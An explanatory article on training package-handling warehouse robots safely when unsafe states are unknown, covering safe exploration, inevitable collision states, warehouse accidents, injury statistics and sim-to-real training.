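# Package-sorting warehouse robots and how to train them safely when the unsafe states are unknown

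## What does a package-sorting robot do, and what is an unsafe state?

A package-sorting robot moves parcels through a warehouse or mail centre. Depending on the type, it lifts parcels out of a pile, turns them so a scanner can read the label, sets them on a belt, or carries them to the chute for their destination. Engineers traditionally programmed each movement of an industrial robot individually. That is hard to do for parcels, because they differ in size, weight, wrapping and contents and tend to arrive in heaps. Operators therefore increasingly rely on machine learning, in which software adjusts its behaviour using data or trial and error.

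A robot learning by trial and error in a warehouse might try actions that crush a box, wreck the robot or injure somebody, and the people who train it cannot list all of those actions beforehand. Researchers in robotics, control theory and AI safety have all worked on how to train a machine without a complete list while doing as little harm as possible.

### The main machines

Most of the learning described here concerns robot arms that do induction, the job of feeding loose parcels one at a time into a sorting system. *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) describes such an arm at Amazon. Parcels reach it in a pile on a conveyor, and the arm picks one, scans it and places it on a small mobile robot. Other arms lift parcels from a pile onto a conveyor. The piles can contain rigid boxes, limp plastic bags and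 semi-rigid containers, some half buried under others. *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version of the equipment. This arm has six joints, a reach of 1.83 metres and a payload of 35 kilograms, and it grips with eight suction cups that the controller can switch on separately.

These arms fail when the software finds no pick they could carry out without a collision, when they lose a parcel, or when they lift two at once. Over a million picks with the baseline software in the 2025 tests, the rates were 4.49% for scenes without a feasible pick, 2.23% for missed picks and 0.84% for multiple picks. Most of these failures only cause delay, since a parcel that stays on the belt or falls back onto it can be tried again. A parcel that lands outside the belt is worse because a person has to deal with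 it, and it may block the cell or be lost or broken.

Sorting modules are sections of conveyor whose belts or rollers run at different speeds or in different directions to separate touching parcels and steer each one into a lane. They have no gripper, and much of the difficulty is coordinating many parcels on a shared network. *Conveyor Parcel Routing with Order-Contiguous Arrivals* (2026) covers the case where parcels from one order must arrive together. Its algorithm quickly finds a workable set of routes, then shortens the total time if given more computing time.

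Mobile robots carry the parcels. In the Amazon system, a drive unit takes each one from the arm to a drop point. The drive unit doesn't have to control how hard it squeezes a box, but it shares floor space with other vehicles and sometimes with people, so its main hazard is collision.

Humanoid robots have recently begun doing conveyor work that people used to do. China Daily's *Humanoid robots introduced to Guangzhou parcel-sorting lines for 24/7 operations* (2026) describes a test of eight robots that pick up small parcels and feed 800 an hour onto the lines. The target for 2027 is 1,600 an hour, which would nearly match human workers. Global Times' *Largest embodied AI robot cluster enters mass parcel-feeding duty at postal hub* describes a larger group in Hangzhou, where 45 robots pick, flip, scan and place small parcels beside ordinary sorters and guided vehicles. Their developer claims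 that each robot handles more than 1,500 parcels an hour.

### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning means training by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A robot arm that sorts parcels illustrates its basic terms.

The state is everything about the robot and its surroundings that matters for what happens next, such as the arm's position and speed, its grip and the parcel it holds. An action is anything the robot can choose to do in that state. For the Amazon arm, one action is a complete pick, defined by the point where the tool touches the parcel, the tool's angle and which suction cups to switch on. After each action the learner receives a reward, a number set by the designers, who might give 1 for a parcel on the conveyor, 0 for a miss and minus 20 for a crushed box. The policy is the rule, often a neural network, that picks an action in each state. An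 episode is one run from a starting state to an end, for instance from a full pile to an empty one.

The standard mathematical model of all this is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A*, a table of probabilities *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*, and a reward for each such step. A discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

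*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

where *r*₀ is the reward for the first action, *r*₁ for the next, and so on. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one.

"Markov" means assuming that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the present state and action. Real parcels don't always fit this assumption, because two boxes can look the same to every sensor but behave differently if the weight inside one sits at one end. Li and colleagues make a similar assumption when they treat the chance of a successful pick as a function of measured features, and they concede that it leaves out unobserved factors such as weight distribution.

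The order of actions matters more in some jobs than in others. The 2023 Amazon system chooses the most promising pick in the current scene and doesn't plan the picks after it. Order matters more when unloading a container, because each parcel removed changes which others the robot can take. In *Container Unloading via Reinforcement Learning*, Rüdiger, Schenke and Weber (2026) trained a policy to choose the next item in a simulated container, where wrong choices caused no physical damage. The policy succeeded 60% of the time on average, compared with 20% for random choice.

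A learner has to make some of those wrong choices. Suppose the first way an arm tries to lift a box works 90% of the time. If the arm then repeats it forever, it will never collect the evidence that another way works 98% of the time. The data don't include the reward for an untried action, so the arm has to try the action to get it, unless the designers can supply it from a model or from similar cases. Researchers call trying such actions exploration, and using the best action found so far exploitation. A common method, ε-greedy, exploits most of the time and takes a random action with a small probability ε.

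Random choice takes no account of danger, so ε-greedy and similar methods always carry some chance of a damaging step, as Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008) point out in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*. Their paper, which is about industrial plants, is an early one to define safe exploration as a separate problem, in which a system tries new actions in order to learn while avoiding or limiting harm. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues named it as a research problem for AI safety in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They observed that designers can hard-code the avoidance of a few known dangers, but that this stops working when there are too many possible failures to anticipate.

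### Harm now, and harm that no action can prevent

A state is unsafe if harm occurs in it, such as the gripper hitting a person or a box bursting. It is also unsafe if no harm has occurred yet but no available action can prevent it.

Hans and colleagues call a step from one state to the next fatal if its reward falls below a threshold that the designers choose. A state is supercritical if no policy starting there can guarantee avoiding a fatal step. In a critical state, some policy can still guarantee this, but at least one available action is fatal or may lead to a supercritical state. For example, an arm swinging towards a steel post is in a critical state if it still has room to brake.

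A related idea in robotics is the inevitable collision state, which *Inevitable collision states* defines as a state from which the robot eventually hits something whatever trajectory it follows, given how the robot and the obstacles move. The usual cause is momentum. LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, works through the simplest case, a point of unit mass on a line with a maximum braking force of one unit. At speed *v*, the point needs a distance of *v*²/2 to stop. An arm that can slow down at a rate of at most *a* needs *v*²/(2*a*).

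Suppose the arm can slow down by 5 metres per second every second, and the post is 30 centimetres ahead. At 1 metre per second, the gripper needs 10 centimetres to stop, so it can stop in time. At 2 metres per second, it needs 40 centimetres, so a collision is already certain unless it can swerve, even though it has touched nothing and every sensor reading is normal. Doubling the speed makes the zone in front of the post where the gripper can no longer brake in time four times as deep.

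The arm may need more room to stop when it is carrying a parcel. If a heavy box tears away from the suction cups whenever the arm brakes at more than 2.5 metres per second squared, stopping from 2 metres per second without dropping the box takes at least 80 centimetres. At that speed, if the arm is between 40 and 80 centimetres from the post, it can avoid the post only by dropping the box.

A learner cannot reliably recognise such states from their reward. Hans and colleagues tested their method on a simplified simulation of a gas turbine, in which more fuel gives more power but also increases a damaging vibration called humming. In their equations, a step into the state with fuel at 0.9 and humming at 3 earns a reward of about 2.9, well above both the danger threshold of minus 1 and the 1.166 that the best policy averages. A learner that judged states by their immediate reward would therefore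 steer towards this one. But even if it then cut the fuel as fast as the rules allow, the next rewards would be roughly 1.9, 0 and minus 3.6, the last of which is fatal. Holding or raising the fuel would make the humming grow even faster.

Finding these states in advance is hard even with a full description of the robot and its surroundings. LaValle notes that planning programs generally do not compute the region of inevitable collision because it is too complicated, and that this gets harder with more momentum and clutter. Instead, the programs check only for the obstacles, so they can waste much of their search on states from which a collision is already unavoidable.

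Before anyone can use the definition on parcels, they need to decide whether being stuck counts as unsafe. LaValle explains that a car that has driven into a dead-end alley and cannot reverse is not in an inevitable collision state, because it can stop and stay put. The same is true of an arm wedged against the frame of its cell. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) applies a stricter rule, under which the robot may enter a new state only if it can also get back to states already classed as safe. This rule seems better for a robot that is supposed to go on learning without a person to free it.

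Hans and colleagues count an action as fatal if it has any chance of causing a fatal step. Every lift has some chance of ending in a drop, so if a dropped parcel counts as harm, the only safe policy is never to lift one. Any usable standard has to tolerate some probability or some amount of harm. People have to choose that level, because training data can't determine it.

### What "unknown" can mean

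When people say that the location of a hazard is unknown, they may mean that nobody knows where an obstacle or a person is, which combinations of speed, force and posture cause a failure, what a particular parcel contains or tolerates, or what hazards people have overlooked entirely. A camera or a floor plan can largely show where obstacles and people are, and a camera helps somewhat with the parcel. Neither can show which combinations cause a failure or which hazards have been overlooked.

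Janson, Hu and Pavone (2018), in *Safe Motion Planning in Unknown Environments*, study obstacles that come into view only as the robot moves. Their rule is that the robot must treat unobserved space as possibly solid and never enter an inevitable collision state with respect to it. In their example, a robot's stopping distance at top speed exceeds its sensor range. Driving at that speed is unsafe even across an empty floor, because the robot cannot confirm in time that the floor is empty. Policies that follow the rule never collide, even when the robot starts with false information about its surroundings. The proof assumes stationary obstacles, noise-free sensors and a robot that always knows its own state. In a warehouse, the floor plan shows the pillars and racks, and the camera shows whatever is in view. A person behind a stack of cages stays unknown until the line of sight opens, and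 the main protection until then is low speed.

Even with a perfect picture of its cell, a robot arm can swing a tall box so fast that the box comes off the suction cups. Li and colleagues found the height of a package useful for predicting failed picks, and they connect it with momentum and the sideways force on the cups. The speed at which a box comes off depends on the arm, the cups and the cardboard together, and can't be read from an image. In Turchetta and colleagues' model, the robot knows exactly where each move leads but not which states and actions are safe. They note that with no prior knowledge about safety, a robot cannot be sure of visiting only safe states. It needs a safe place to start and some reason to expect that similar states are similarly safe. That expectation would fail if, for example, a suction level of 6 were harmless but 6.1 destroyed the box, because tests at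 6 would not reveal the danger.

Whether a state is unsafe also depends on a parcel's contents, which vary from one parcel to the next. According to Li and colleagues, a perception system can estimate a parcel's dimensions and type of material, but its mass and how that mass is distributed are harder to evaluate. Parcels lower in the pile are partly or wholly hidden. A scale or an accurate declaration from the sender would help. Without them, a box of towels and a box of wine glasses can give the learner the same state. The same action then breaks the glasses but does not damage the towels, so the damage looks random in the data.

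The hardest hazards to handle are those nobody has thought of, because nobody can build a detector for them. For failing combinations or fragile contents, engineers know what to look for and can install a cost signal, a measurement separate from reward that registers harm or a near miss. The 2025 Amazon paper mentions that suction cups can tear the address label off a parcel during transfer. Before engineers knew this, a system that scored picks by whether the parcel arrived would have counted such a pick as a success, and the policy would not have learned about the problem however many picks it made. Turchetta and colleagues call it time-consuming or even infeasible to specify every scenario in advance, and Hans and colleagues say much the same about writing down a safety function for a real plant.

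### Ten settings, two of them harmful

A small example lets us compare methods on equal terms. A robot arm lifts mixed parcels from a pile onto a conveyor. It has ten handling settings, with five suction levels at each of two speeds. For a certain kind of parcel, two of the settings cause damage one time in ten, and the other eight never do. The two damaging settings are unknown to the robot and could be any of 45 possible pairs.

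In the simple version of the example, a camera over the conveyor immediately detects a torn or crushed parcel and sends a cost signal. Each lift is an episode of one action and does not affect the next, so all harm is immediate and the arm cannot get stuck in a state it cannot leave. The two harmful settings follow no pattern. Strong suction may tear thin wrapping, and weak suction at high speed may let a box fly off, so the harmful settings need not be similar, and finding one does not help the robot find the other. The robot knows too little about both the settings and the parcel, but the example leaves out hidden people and unnamed hazards. These simplifications make the robot's task easier, except for the lack of a pattern, which makes it harder.

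An exposure is any lift with a harmful setting, whether or not anything breaks, while a violation is a lift that damages the parcel. An arm that chose among the ten settings at random for 1,000 lifts of this kind of parcel would have about 200 exposures and 20 violations. An ε-greedy arm that had settled on a harmless setting, but still picked at random in one lift out of ten, would damage about one parcel in 500 for as long as it kept exploring.

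The owner of the parcels cares about violations, but they are also the only direct evidence the arm gets about which settings to avoid. A clean lift is only weak evidence that a setting is safe, since a harmful setting produces one nine times in ten. A harmful setting would even produce ten clean lifts in a row about 35% of the time.

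## Why can the hazards in a warehouse not all be listed before training?

People can list most of the ways warehouse machines regularly hurt workers, but not every unsafe state, because whether a state is unsafe often depends on a combination of things, such as what is in a box, who is standing nearby and what the other robots are doing. Some combinations are so rare that nobody has seen them yet, and others do harm that only shows up weeks later.

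Warehouses had this problem before any robot learned by trial and error. Police said one of the three accidents described next did not involve an advanced AI robot, and there is no clear evidence that a learning system caused the other two.

### Three accidents

On 5 December 2018, a can of bear repellent discharged in an Amazon warehouse in Robbinsville, New Jersey. *24 Amazon workers sent to hospital after robot accidentally unleashes bear spray* (Youn, 2018) reports that 24 workers went to hospital, one in critical condition, and another 30 needed treatment at the scene. The first accounts disagreed about the cause. *Bear Repellent Discharge Sends 2 Dozen Amazon Employees to Hospital* (Morris, 2018) reports that the can fell off a shelf. The official investigation concluded that an automated machine had accidentally punctured it.

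That description does not include what the machine was doing at the time or whether it had learned any of its behaviour. It is also unclear whether Amazon had listed this hazard. A pressurised can of irritant is an obvious danger once somebody thinks of it, but a machine that occasionally punctures cans may puncture many that only make a mess, such as cans of soup, before it punctures a dangerous one.

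The second accident happened on 16 July 2021 at the online grocer Ocado's warehouse in Erith, south-east London, where robots run on a large grid. Three of the robots collided and caused a fire, according to Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021). London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021) reports that 15 fire engines and around 100 firefighters responded, and that around 800 staff were evacuated. The call came at 12:42, and crews had the fire under control at 02:17 the next morning. Nobody was hurt, and the fire damaged less than 1% of the grid.

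Ocado had certainly listed fire as a hazard. A fire in 2019 had destroyed its Andover warehouse, which Reuters reported needed a total rebuild. Grocery Gazette's *Thousands of Ocado orders cancelled after fire* traces the Andover fire to a faulty charging unit that set a robot alight. Ocado reviewed its fire safety that year, and it credits measures from the review with containing the later fire at Erith. So listing the hazard helped, even though the Erith fire started differently. Ocado's statement does not explain why the robots collided or mention learning.

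In November 2023, a robot at a vegetable packing plant in Goseong, South Korea, pressed a man against a conveyor belt and killed him. He worked for a company that installs industrial robots and had come to check whether this one was working properly. An early report, *S. Korean worker killed by industrial robot* (The Korea Times, 2023), said the robot had apparently failed to distinguish him from the boxes of peppers it was lifting.

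Police gave a different account in CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023). The head of the investigation said the robot was a simple machine for putting boxes on pallets, not an advanced AI robot. Another official said the man had approached it holding a box, which had probably triggered its box-detecting sensors. Daily Herald's *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death* reports that police thought the early evidence pointed more to human error than to a fault in the machine.

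The general hazard was well known. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, had warned on its website years earlier that many robot accidents happen during programming, maintenance, testing or setup, when a worker may be within the robot's reach. Anyone assessing the plant could have listed "inspector within reach of a live robot". They might not have thought of an inspector holding a box, which produces the same sensor reading as an ordinary delivery.

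### Robot accidents in official records

The severe injury reports that US employers file with OSHA help show how typical these accidents are. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) covers 77 robot accidents reported from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots were involved in 54 of them, which caused 66 injuries, mostly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. The other 23 involved mobile robots and caused 27 injuries, mostly fractures of the legs and feet.

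Deaths follow a similar pattern. Safety+Health's *Study of robot-related worker deaths highlights safety challenges* summarises a study that counted 41 robot-related deaths in the US between 1992 and 2017. A robot struck the worker in 78% of them, often during maintenance, and 83% involved stationary robots.

*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* covers 369 accidents that injured operators in South Korea between 2009 and 2019. Over half happened when part of a robot trapped somebody, and a third were impacts or collisions, according to a summary by MSC Direct, an industrial supplier.

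All of these counts come mainly or partly from factories, which had 355 of the 369 Korean accidents. They also don't include how many hours people spent near each type of robot, so we can't tell from 54 accidents against 23 whether stationary robots are more dangerous or just more common. But the records do suggest that severe accidents fall into a few recurring types, which makes it easier to list hazards.

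*Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001-2020* includes less severe injuries, some of which didn't involve being hit or trapped. Contact with objects and equipment made up 57.9% of the claims, and overexertion and similar bodily strain made up 20.6%. A list of places where a robot can hit somebody would miss the strain injuries.

### Injuries at Amazon's robotic sites

The best-known study of warehouse robots and injuries, *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025), covers strain as well as impact. It compared Amazon's robotic fulfilment centres with its conventional ones and found that robotics was associated with 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more non-severe injuries.

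George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) distinguishes severe injuries from non-severe ones. Severe injuries, such as broken bones and bad falls, make people miss work. Non-severe injuries, such as sprains, strains and repetitive motion problems, often lead to lighter duties rather than missed work. Non-severe injuries increased most sharply in busy periods such as Prime Day and the winter holidays.

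Together, the two percentage changes can mean more injuries overall. Suppose a conventional site has 100 injuries, 30 of them severe. Applying the study's figures gives 18 severe and about 124 non-severe injuries, or 142 in total. The total would fall only if more than about two-thirds of the original injuries were severe.

The data cover more than 150 warehouses from 2016 to 2019, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026). Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*, which is about an earlier draft, gives more than 140 warehouses from 2016 to 2020. That draft (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2023) lists "difference-in-differences-in-differences" among its keywords. The simplest difference-in-differences design compares the change in injuries at one group of sites with the change at another, so anything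 affecting both groups equally cancels out. A third difference repeats the comparison across another division, such as busy and quiet periods. This can control for only some of the ways the sites might have differed anyway.

Burtch and colleagues attribute at least part of the rise in non-severe injuries to a faster pace of work. They also read thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. Some workers at robotic sites described the work as less exhausting but said managers expected them to pick two or three times as many items. These posts help explain the injury numbers, although nobody has checked them against conditions in the warehouses.

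The study can't show that a particular robot caused a particular injury, or how safe Amazon's sites are now. It also has little bearing on robot arms that learn. Amazon only began testing Robin, its arm for lifting packages out of mixed piles, in 2021, according to Infobae's *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos* (2026). The study's data had ended by then, whichever account of its dates is correct.

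Amazon disputes the idea that more robots make its warehouses less safe. It told Ars Technica, a technology news site, that between 2019 and 2025 its global rate of recordable incidents fell by 43% and its rate of incidents with lost time fell by 70%. IBTimes UK points out that these figures cover the whole company and do not separate robotic sites from the rest. Fortune (2024) reports a more relevant figure from Amazon, that injuries in 2023 were 8.5% lower at its robotic warehouses than at its non-automated ones. This is Amazon's own simple comparison, and the two kinds of site may differ in other ways, such as their age or what they stock.

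An investigation by the news outlet Reveal found that by the end of 2016, Amazon's robotic warehouses had higher injury rates than its traditional ones (Carrier Management, 2020). Amazon has objected to the use of old data in similar reports by a coalition of unions (iProUP, *Amazon amplía su flota de robots*).

Part of this disagreement may be about which injuries count as serious. DC Velocity quotes Amazon's complaint that critics had treated a broader statistic as a serious injury rate. That statistic counts both injuries that keep people off work and those that lead to restricted duties or a transfer. If robots reduce injuries that keep people off work but increase the others, as Burtch and colleagues found, the combined rate can rise while the worst injuries become rarer.

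### Why some hazards stay off the list

The hazards can't all be listed partly because parcels contain so many different products. According to Infobae, Amazon's Sparrow arm can recognise hundreds of millions of products. With ten ways of handling each one, there would be billions of combinations to test. A retailer can reduce that number by grouping its stock, so that one rule covers every aerosol. But a parcel carrier often doesn't know what is in a box, and even a retailer doesn't know whether a particular carton got damp on its way to the warehouse.

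Rare contents are also hard to discover by experience. Suppose one parcel in a million contains something that would cause an emergency if the box were crushed. After a million parcels, an arm still has a 37% chance of never having handled one. In that case, its record does not show whether it would handle such a parcel safely.

People are harder to predict than parcels because they enter areas that are supposed to be clear of people. Barriers work as long as nobody has a reason to cross them, but robot failures keep giving workers a reason. IBTimes UK's *'Who Knows?'* (2026) describes a worker at Amazon's site in Tracy, California, whose job includes coordinating the response when equipment stops or packages get stuck. If a worker has to reach into a robot's cell to free a package, the robot's failures determine when people come within its reach. An arm trained only on normal operation may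 have almost no data about those moments.

A complete list of hazards can also go out of date. The Tracy site opened in 2023 with about 1,000 employees and now has more than 3,000. Small changes can create hazards too. Ignoring reaction time, a vehicle that brakes at 2 metres per second squared and can see 1 metre ahead at a blind corner can safely travel at up to 2 metres per second. If somebody parks a stack of cages that cuts the view to half a metre, the limit falls to about 1.4 metres per second, and the same vehicle is no longer safe at its earlier speed.

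New packaging can make a previously safe robot arm setting unsafe. If a supplier replaces cardboard with thin plastic, a suction setting that had never damaged anything may tear parcels open.

Hazards also arise between robots, and testing one robot on its own reveals little about them. Fortune (2019) describes a site in Goodyear, Arizona, where robots crisscross the floor carrying packages and drop them into chutes by zip code. A fleet of 1,000 robots contains 499,500 possible pairs and about 166 million possible groups of three, and the robots in each group can have many different positions and speeds.

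Traffic-management software affects which robots meet and where. Amazon claims that its DeepFleet models, which coordinate the robots' movements, have cut the fleet's travel time by 10%. Better routing may well reduce collisions, but it may also make an earlier list of dangerous junctions outdated.

Finally, some harm appears too late for anyone to connect it with an action. *Unfulfilled* (Kowalski, 2025) describes two common types of warehouse robot: carts that accompany workers and low vehicles that bring shelves to them. Both set the route and the pace. A worker who keeps up with a robot for a season may strain a shoulder, even though no single delivery caused the injury.

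Reinforcement learning handles delayed harm badly. An arm that makes one lift every four seconds makes 36,000 in a 40-hour week. Even with a discount factor γ as high as 0.9999 per lift, harm that appears a week later counts for less than 3% as much as immediate harm. The learner would also have to work out which of the 36,000 lifts contributed. If the designers reward it only for speed, its data will not include the injury. A milder version of the problem occurs when a glass breaks inside an intact box and only the customer finds out.

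### Closed grids and shared floors

Where a robot works strongly affects how many of its hazards people can list before training. Many of Amazon's mobile robots carry shelves inside restricted areas, while a newer one, Proteus, moves through spaces it shares with people.

Inside a closed grid, the floor and the permitted moves are known. A grid of 100 by 50 cells with four moves from each has at most 20,000 combinations of position and move, and a computer can check them all. Engineers also don't need to list the millions of possible groups of robots. They can have the software keep each robot out of any cell that another robot occupies or has reserved, and that one rule covers every pair and every group of three.

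Such a rule protects people only if the robots follow it. A worn brake, a lost radio message or a software error can put two robots in the same place. Three robots collided at Erith even though it was a closed grid. The charging fault at Andover was unrelated to where the robots were allowed to go. People also enter closed areas for maintenance, which is when many of the recorded accidents happened.

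A fixed map of a shared floor can't include the people, because they move. Designers can mark the racks and doorways, set lower speeds near blind corners and add sensors, but the robot still has to detect people as it drives. In the Ohio study, 75.7% of the claims involved robot arms for collaborative work in a shared workspace. This gives some idea of how much sharing a floor matters, but the evidence is limited because we don't know how many of Ohio's robots worked in such spaces.

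An arm that feeds parcels onto a conveyor often falls between these cases. A fence can keep people out of the arm's cell most of the time, and the frame and belt have fixed positions, but the parcels keep changing.

### What a site risk assessment finds and misses

The usual way to list hazards is a site risk assessment. Assessors go through each task, including cleaning and repairs, and ask what could hurt somebody. They estimate how bad each injury would be and how likely it is, then add guards, change the procedure or slow the machine down until they consider the remaining risk acceptable. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration*, for example, scores severity on a scale that starts at 1, for contact that only startles the operator. Bruises and cuts that need treatment score 4, and deeper cuts or crushing with no lasting effects score 5 or 6.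 The scores depend on the type of contact, its energy and the part of the body, and draw on OSHA's records of finger injuries.

A competent assessor would probably find most of the hazards that keep recurring. Being struck or trapped accounts for most of the Korean accidents and most of the American deaths, and an assessor would look for both. Inspectors can also find harm that builds up slowly. In 2015, OSHA sent a hazard letter about a robotic Amazon warehouse in New Jersey, citing repeated bending and exertion and shifts of up to ten hours on foot. It recommended extra breaks or rotating workers between tasks. The letter predates the period that Burtch and colleagues studied.

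Workers can report hazards that assessors overlook. Amazon reports that more than 200,000 employees used its internal tool for safety suggestions in 2025. Some of the resulting changes are simple, such as better lighting along walkways.

This argument relies on how concentrated the recorded accidents are, because a direct test would have to compare the hazards an assessment listed with all those that later turned up. Injury records omit hazards that haven't injured anyone yet. Common hazards can also be hard to recognise. GAO (2024), the US Congress's audit office, found that overexertion causes the most injuries in warehouses and that OSHA's inspectors needed updated guidance on identifying it. Listing a hazard doesn't remove it either. According to Reveal, Amazon kept putting productivity ahead of safety after the 2015 letter.

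Learning makes the hazards harder to list because an arm that is still exploring may try a grip it has never used before. An assessor who watches a programmed arm for a few days may see nearly everything it does, but for a learning arm the assessor has to judge everything the hardware allows. Physical limits such as fences, force limits and emergency stops help because they don't depend on what the policy does, and they are most useful for protecting people.

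They do less to protect the parcels. In the example with ten handling settings, an assessor would probably write down that the arm might tear or crush a parcel, and might ask for the camera that detects damage. But that entry would name only the kind of harm. To be useful as a hazard map, it would have to identify which two settings cause the damage, and the assessor has no better way to find that out than the robot does.

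## How are package-handling robots trained today?

Developers seem to do fairly little trial-and-error training on live package-handling robots. In most published cases, they run the early trial and error in a simulator, or they skip it and train the policy on records of past work. The robot then uses the same policy for days or weeks while cameras and other sensors record the result of each attempt. Engineers use those records to train the next version.

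Developers train package-handling robots on data from simulators, logs of working fleets, human demonstrations and reinforcement learning on physical robots, often in combination. Each source includes different failures, and training does not teach a policy to avoid a kind of damage that never appears in its data.

### Simulation

Rüdiger and colleagues trained their container-unloading policy in a simulator, where an arm can drop ten thousand boxes without breaking one. They point out that simulation is usually cheaper and faster than training on hardware and can't hurt anyone. The policy can make any mistake the simulator can represent, but someone has to program the physics of each one.

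Very simple physics can be good enough for the job. In *Optimizing Parcels Sorting Through Reinforcement Learning for Intralogistics*, Roveda, Maccarini and colleagues describe a sorting module they trained at SUPSI, a university of applied sciences in southern Switzerland. Its surface consists of 25 square units, each 20 centimetres wide, and the policy sets the speed and direction of every unit. Parcels arrive in a batch, and the module must space them out by the exit so that later machines can process them. It must handle 6,000 parcels an hour, or one every 0.6 seconds.

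In the simulator, each parcel moves at the speed and in the direction of the unit under its centre. The researchers left out friction and inertia, which they considered negligible for parcels of up to 2 kilograms. If two parcels would overlap sideways, the program corrects their positions without calculating any force between them. The reward depends on the smallest gap between neighbouring parcels as they leave, with a bonus when at least three parcels are present and all are apart.

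The learning algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much each update can change the policy, so one misleading batch of experience can't ruin it. After 16 hours of training, the policy sorted about 97% of 1,000 simulated parcels correctly.

On the real machine, accuracy was 96.5% with parcels alone and 94% with envelopes mixed in. The researchers had first retrained the camera software to recognise envelopes, but the policy had never handled them. The drop in accuracy is modest for objects that grip the surface less and move in more complicated ways, though at full speed it means about 360 errors an hour instead of 210. Training with crude physics therefore seems adequate for making gaps. Accuracy doesn't measure gentle handling, however, because a parcel that slams into its neighbour still counts as a success if the two leave with a gap between them.

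### The sim-to-real gap

A policy trained in simulation can behave differently on a real robot because the simulator differs from the physical world. This difference is called the sim-to-real gap, and it is most worrying for safety when the simulator leaves out a failure.

Suppose an arm presses its suction cups onto a box with a force of 60 newtons, and the simulator gives every box a stiffness of 30 newtons per millimetre. Every simulated box compresses by 2 millimetres and springs back. In the warehouse, a damp box with a stiffness of only 5 newtons per millimetre compresses by 12 millimetres. If cardboard creases permanently at 8 millimetres, the arm has crushed the box. A policy trained in this simulator may have pressed on a million boxes without crushing any. If pressing harder also improved the seal, the policy will have learned to press hard.

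Rüdiger and colleagues' simulator has this limitation. Its packages are all rigid and have the same weight and friction. To test a pick, the program pulls the chosen package upwards with a force of 20 newtons for 0.3 seconds, and removes it from the container if it moves at least 20 centimetres. A policy trained in this simulator can learn which packages have others on top of them, but not which are too weak to lift. The researchers list these simplifications and call the work a proof of concept.

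A common remedy is domain randomization, in which designers vary the simulator's physical properties from run to run so that the policy has to work under all of them. This only helps with properties the designers think to vary, so in the crushed-box example they would need to include some very soft boxes and add a rule for when cardboard creases.

### Learning from collapsed stacks

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborate sim and real*, combined domain randomization with real failures. Their system, CoPack, controls robot arms that stack parcels in containers at sorting centres run by JD Logistics, a Chinese delivery company. The parcels arrive one at a time, and a badly placed one can bring down part of the stack.

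To find realistic values for the simulator, the researchers measured more than 100 packages. They measured friction with a force gauge and found each package's centre of mass by hanging it from two strings and comparing the tensions. In some packages, the centre of mass was about 25% off centre along one axis. A sample of this size captures common variation well, but it will usually miss a property that only one parcel in 1,000 has.

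The policy was trained first with fixed rules for whether a stack would stand, then in a physics engine, which calculates how objects slide, bounce and fall. The rules allowed about a million training episodes in 200 hours, while the physics engine allowed only about 50,000 in the same time. Adding packages that deform or have irregular shapes would have cut this to about 1,000. At that rate, 50,000 episodes would take 10,000 hours, which is more than a year. Designers may therefore leave crushable boxes out of a simulator to save computing time, even when they know real boxes get crushed.

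In the next stage, the arms used the simulator-trained policy in the sorting centres and recorded more than a thousand collapses. In the simulator, the reward had been the parcel's volume for a successful placement and zero for one that caused a collapse. For the recorded collapses, the researchers changed the reward to minus a third of the parcel's volume.

Because these records came from an older policy, many of them showed actions that the newer policy would rarely choose. The program dropped the runs that differed too much from the current policy and weighted the actions in the rest by

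ρ = π_new(*a* | *s*) / π_old(*a* | *s*)

where π_new(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded action *a* in state *s*, and π_old(*a* | *s*) is the same probability for the old policy. An action that the new policy is twice as likely to choose therefore counts double. With this method, the learner can use a collapse many times without causing another one.

On the real arms, the collapse rate was 5.97% of items for the untuned version of CoPack and 4.74% for the tuned version. The tuned version's rate was 35% lower than the 7.31% on other arms, which used an older reinforcement learning method trained without a physics engine. The two versions of CoPack ran at different times, which makes the comparison between them less reliable. A better choice of position wouldn't have prevented some of the remaining collapses, which had causes such as a weak grip or an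 uneven package surface.

The tuned version worked better than the untuned one in the sorting centres but slightly worse in the simulator, where 2.77% of items caused a collapse instead of 2.67%. Anyone who had tested both only in simulation would probably have rejected the tuned version.

Learning from real failures is practical here because collapses are common. About 6% of placements cause one, so collecting a thousand examples takes roughly 17,000 placements. If a kind of damage affected one parcel in 100,000, collecting a thousand examples would take about 100 million placements and break a thousand parcels. Some algorithms try to learn from fewer failures by treating a simulator-trained policy as a safe starting point for cautious exploration.

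### Logs from a working fleet

A working fleet records every attempt, and engineers can train on those records without making the robots try anything new. Amazon has used production records from its Robin arms to train a model that estimates the probability that a proposed pick will succeed. In a 2025 study, Li and colleagues used this existing model to improve picks before the arm carried them out.

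The training data started with 1,000 picks that robots had actually made. A program randomly shifted each pick many times, by moving the contact point slightly or turning the tool. The success model scored the picks before and after each shift, which gave 27,977 examples. A second model learned from these examples which direction of movement led to the higher score. The arm didn't have to carry out the shifted picks, because the success model scored them instead.

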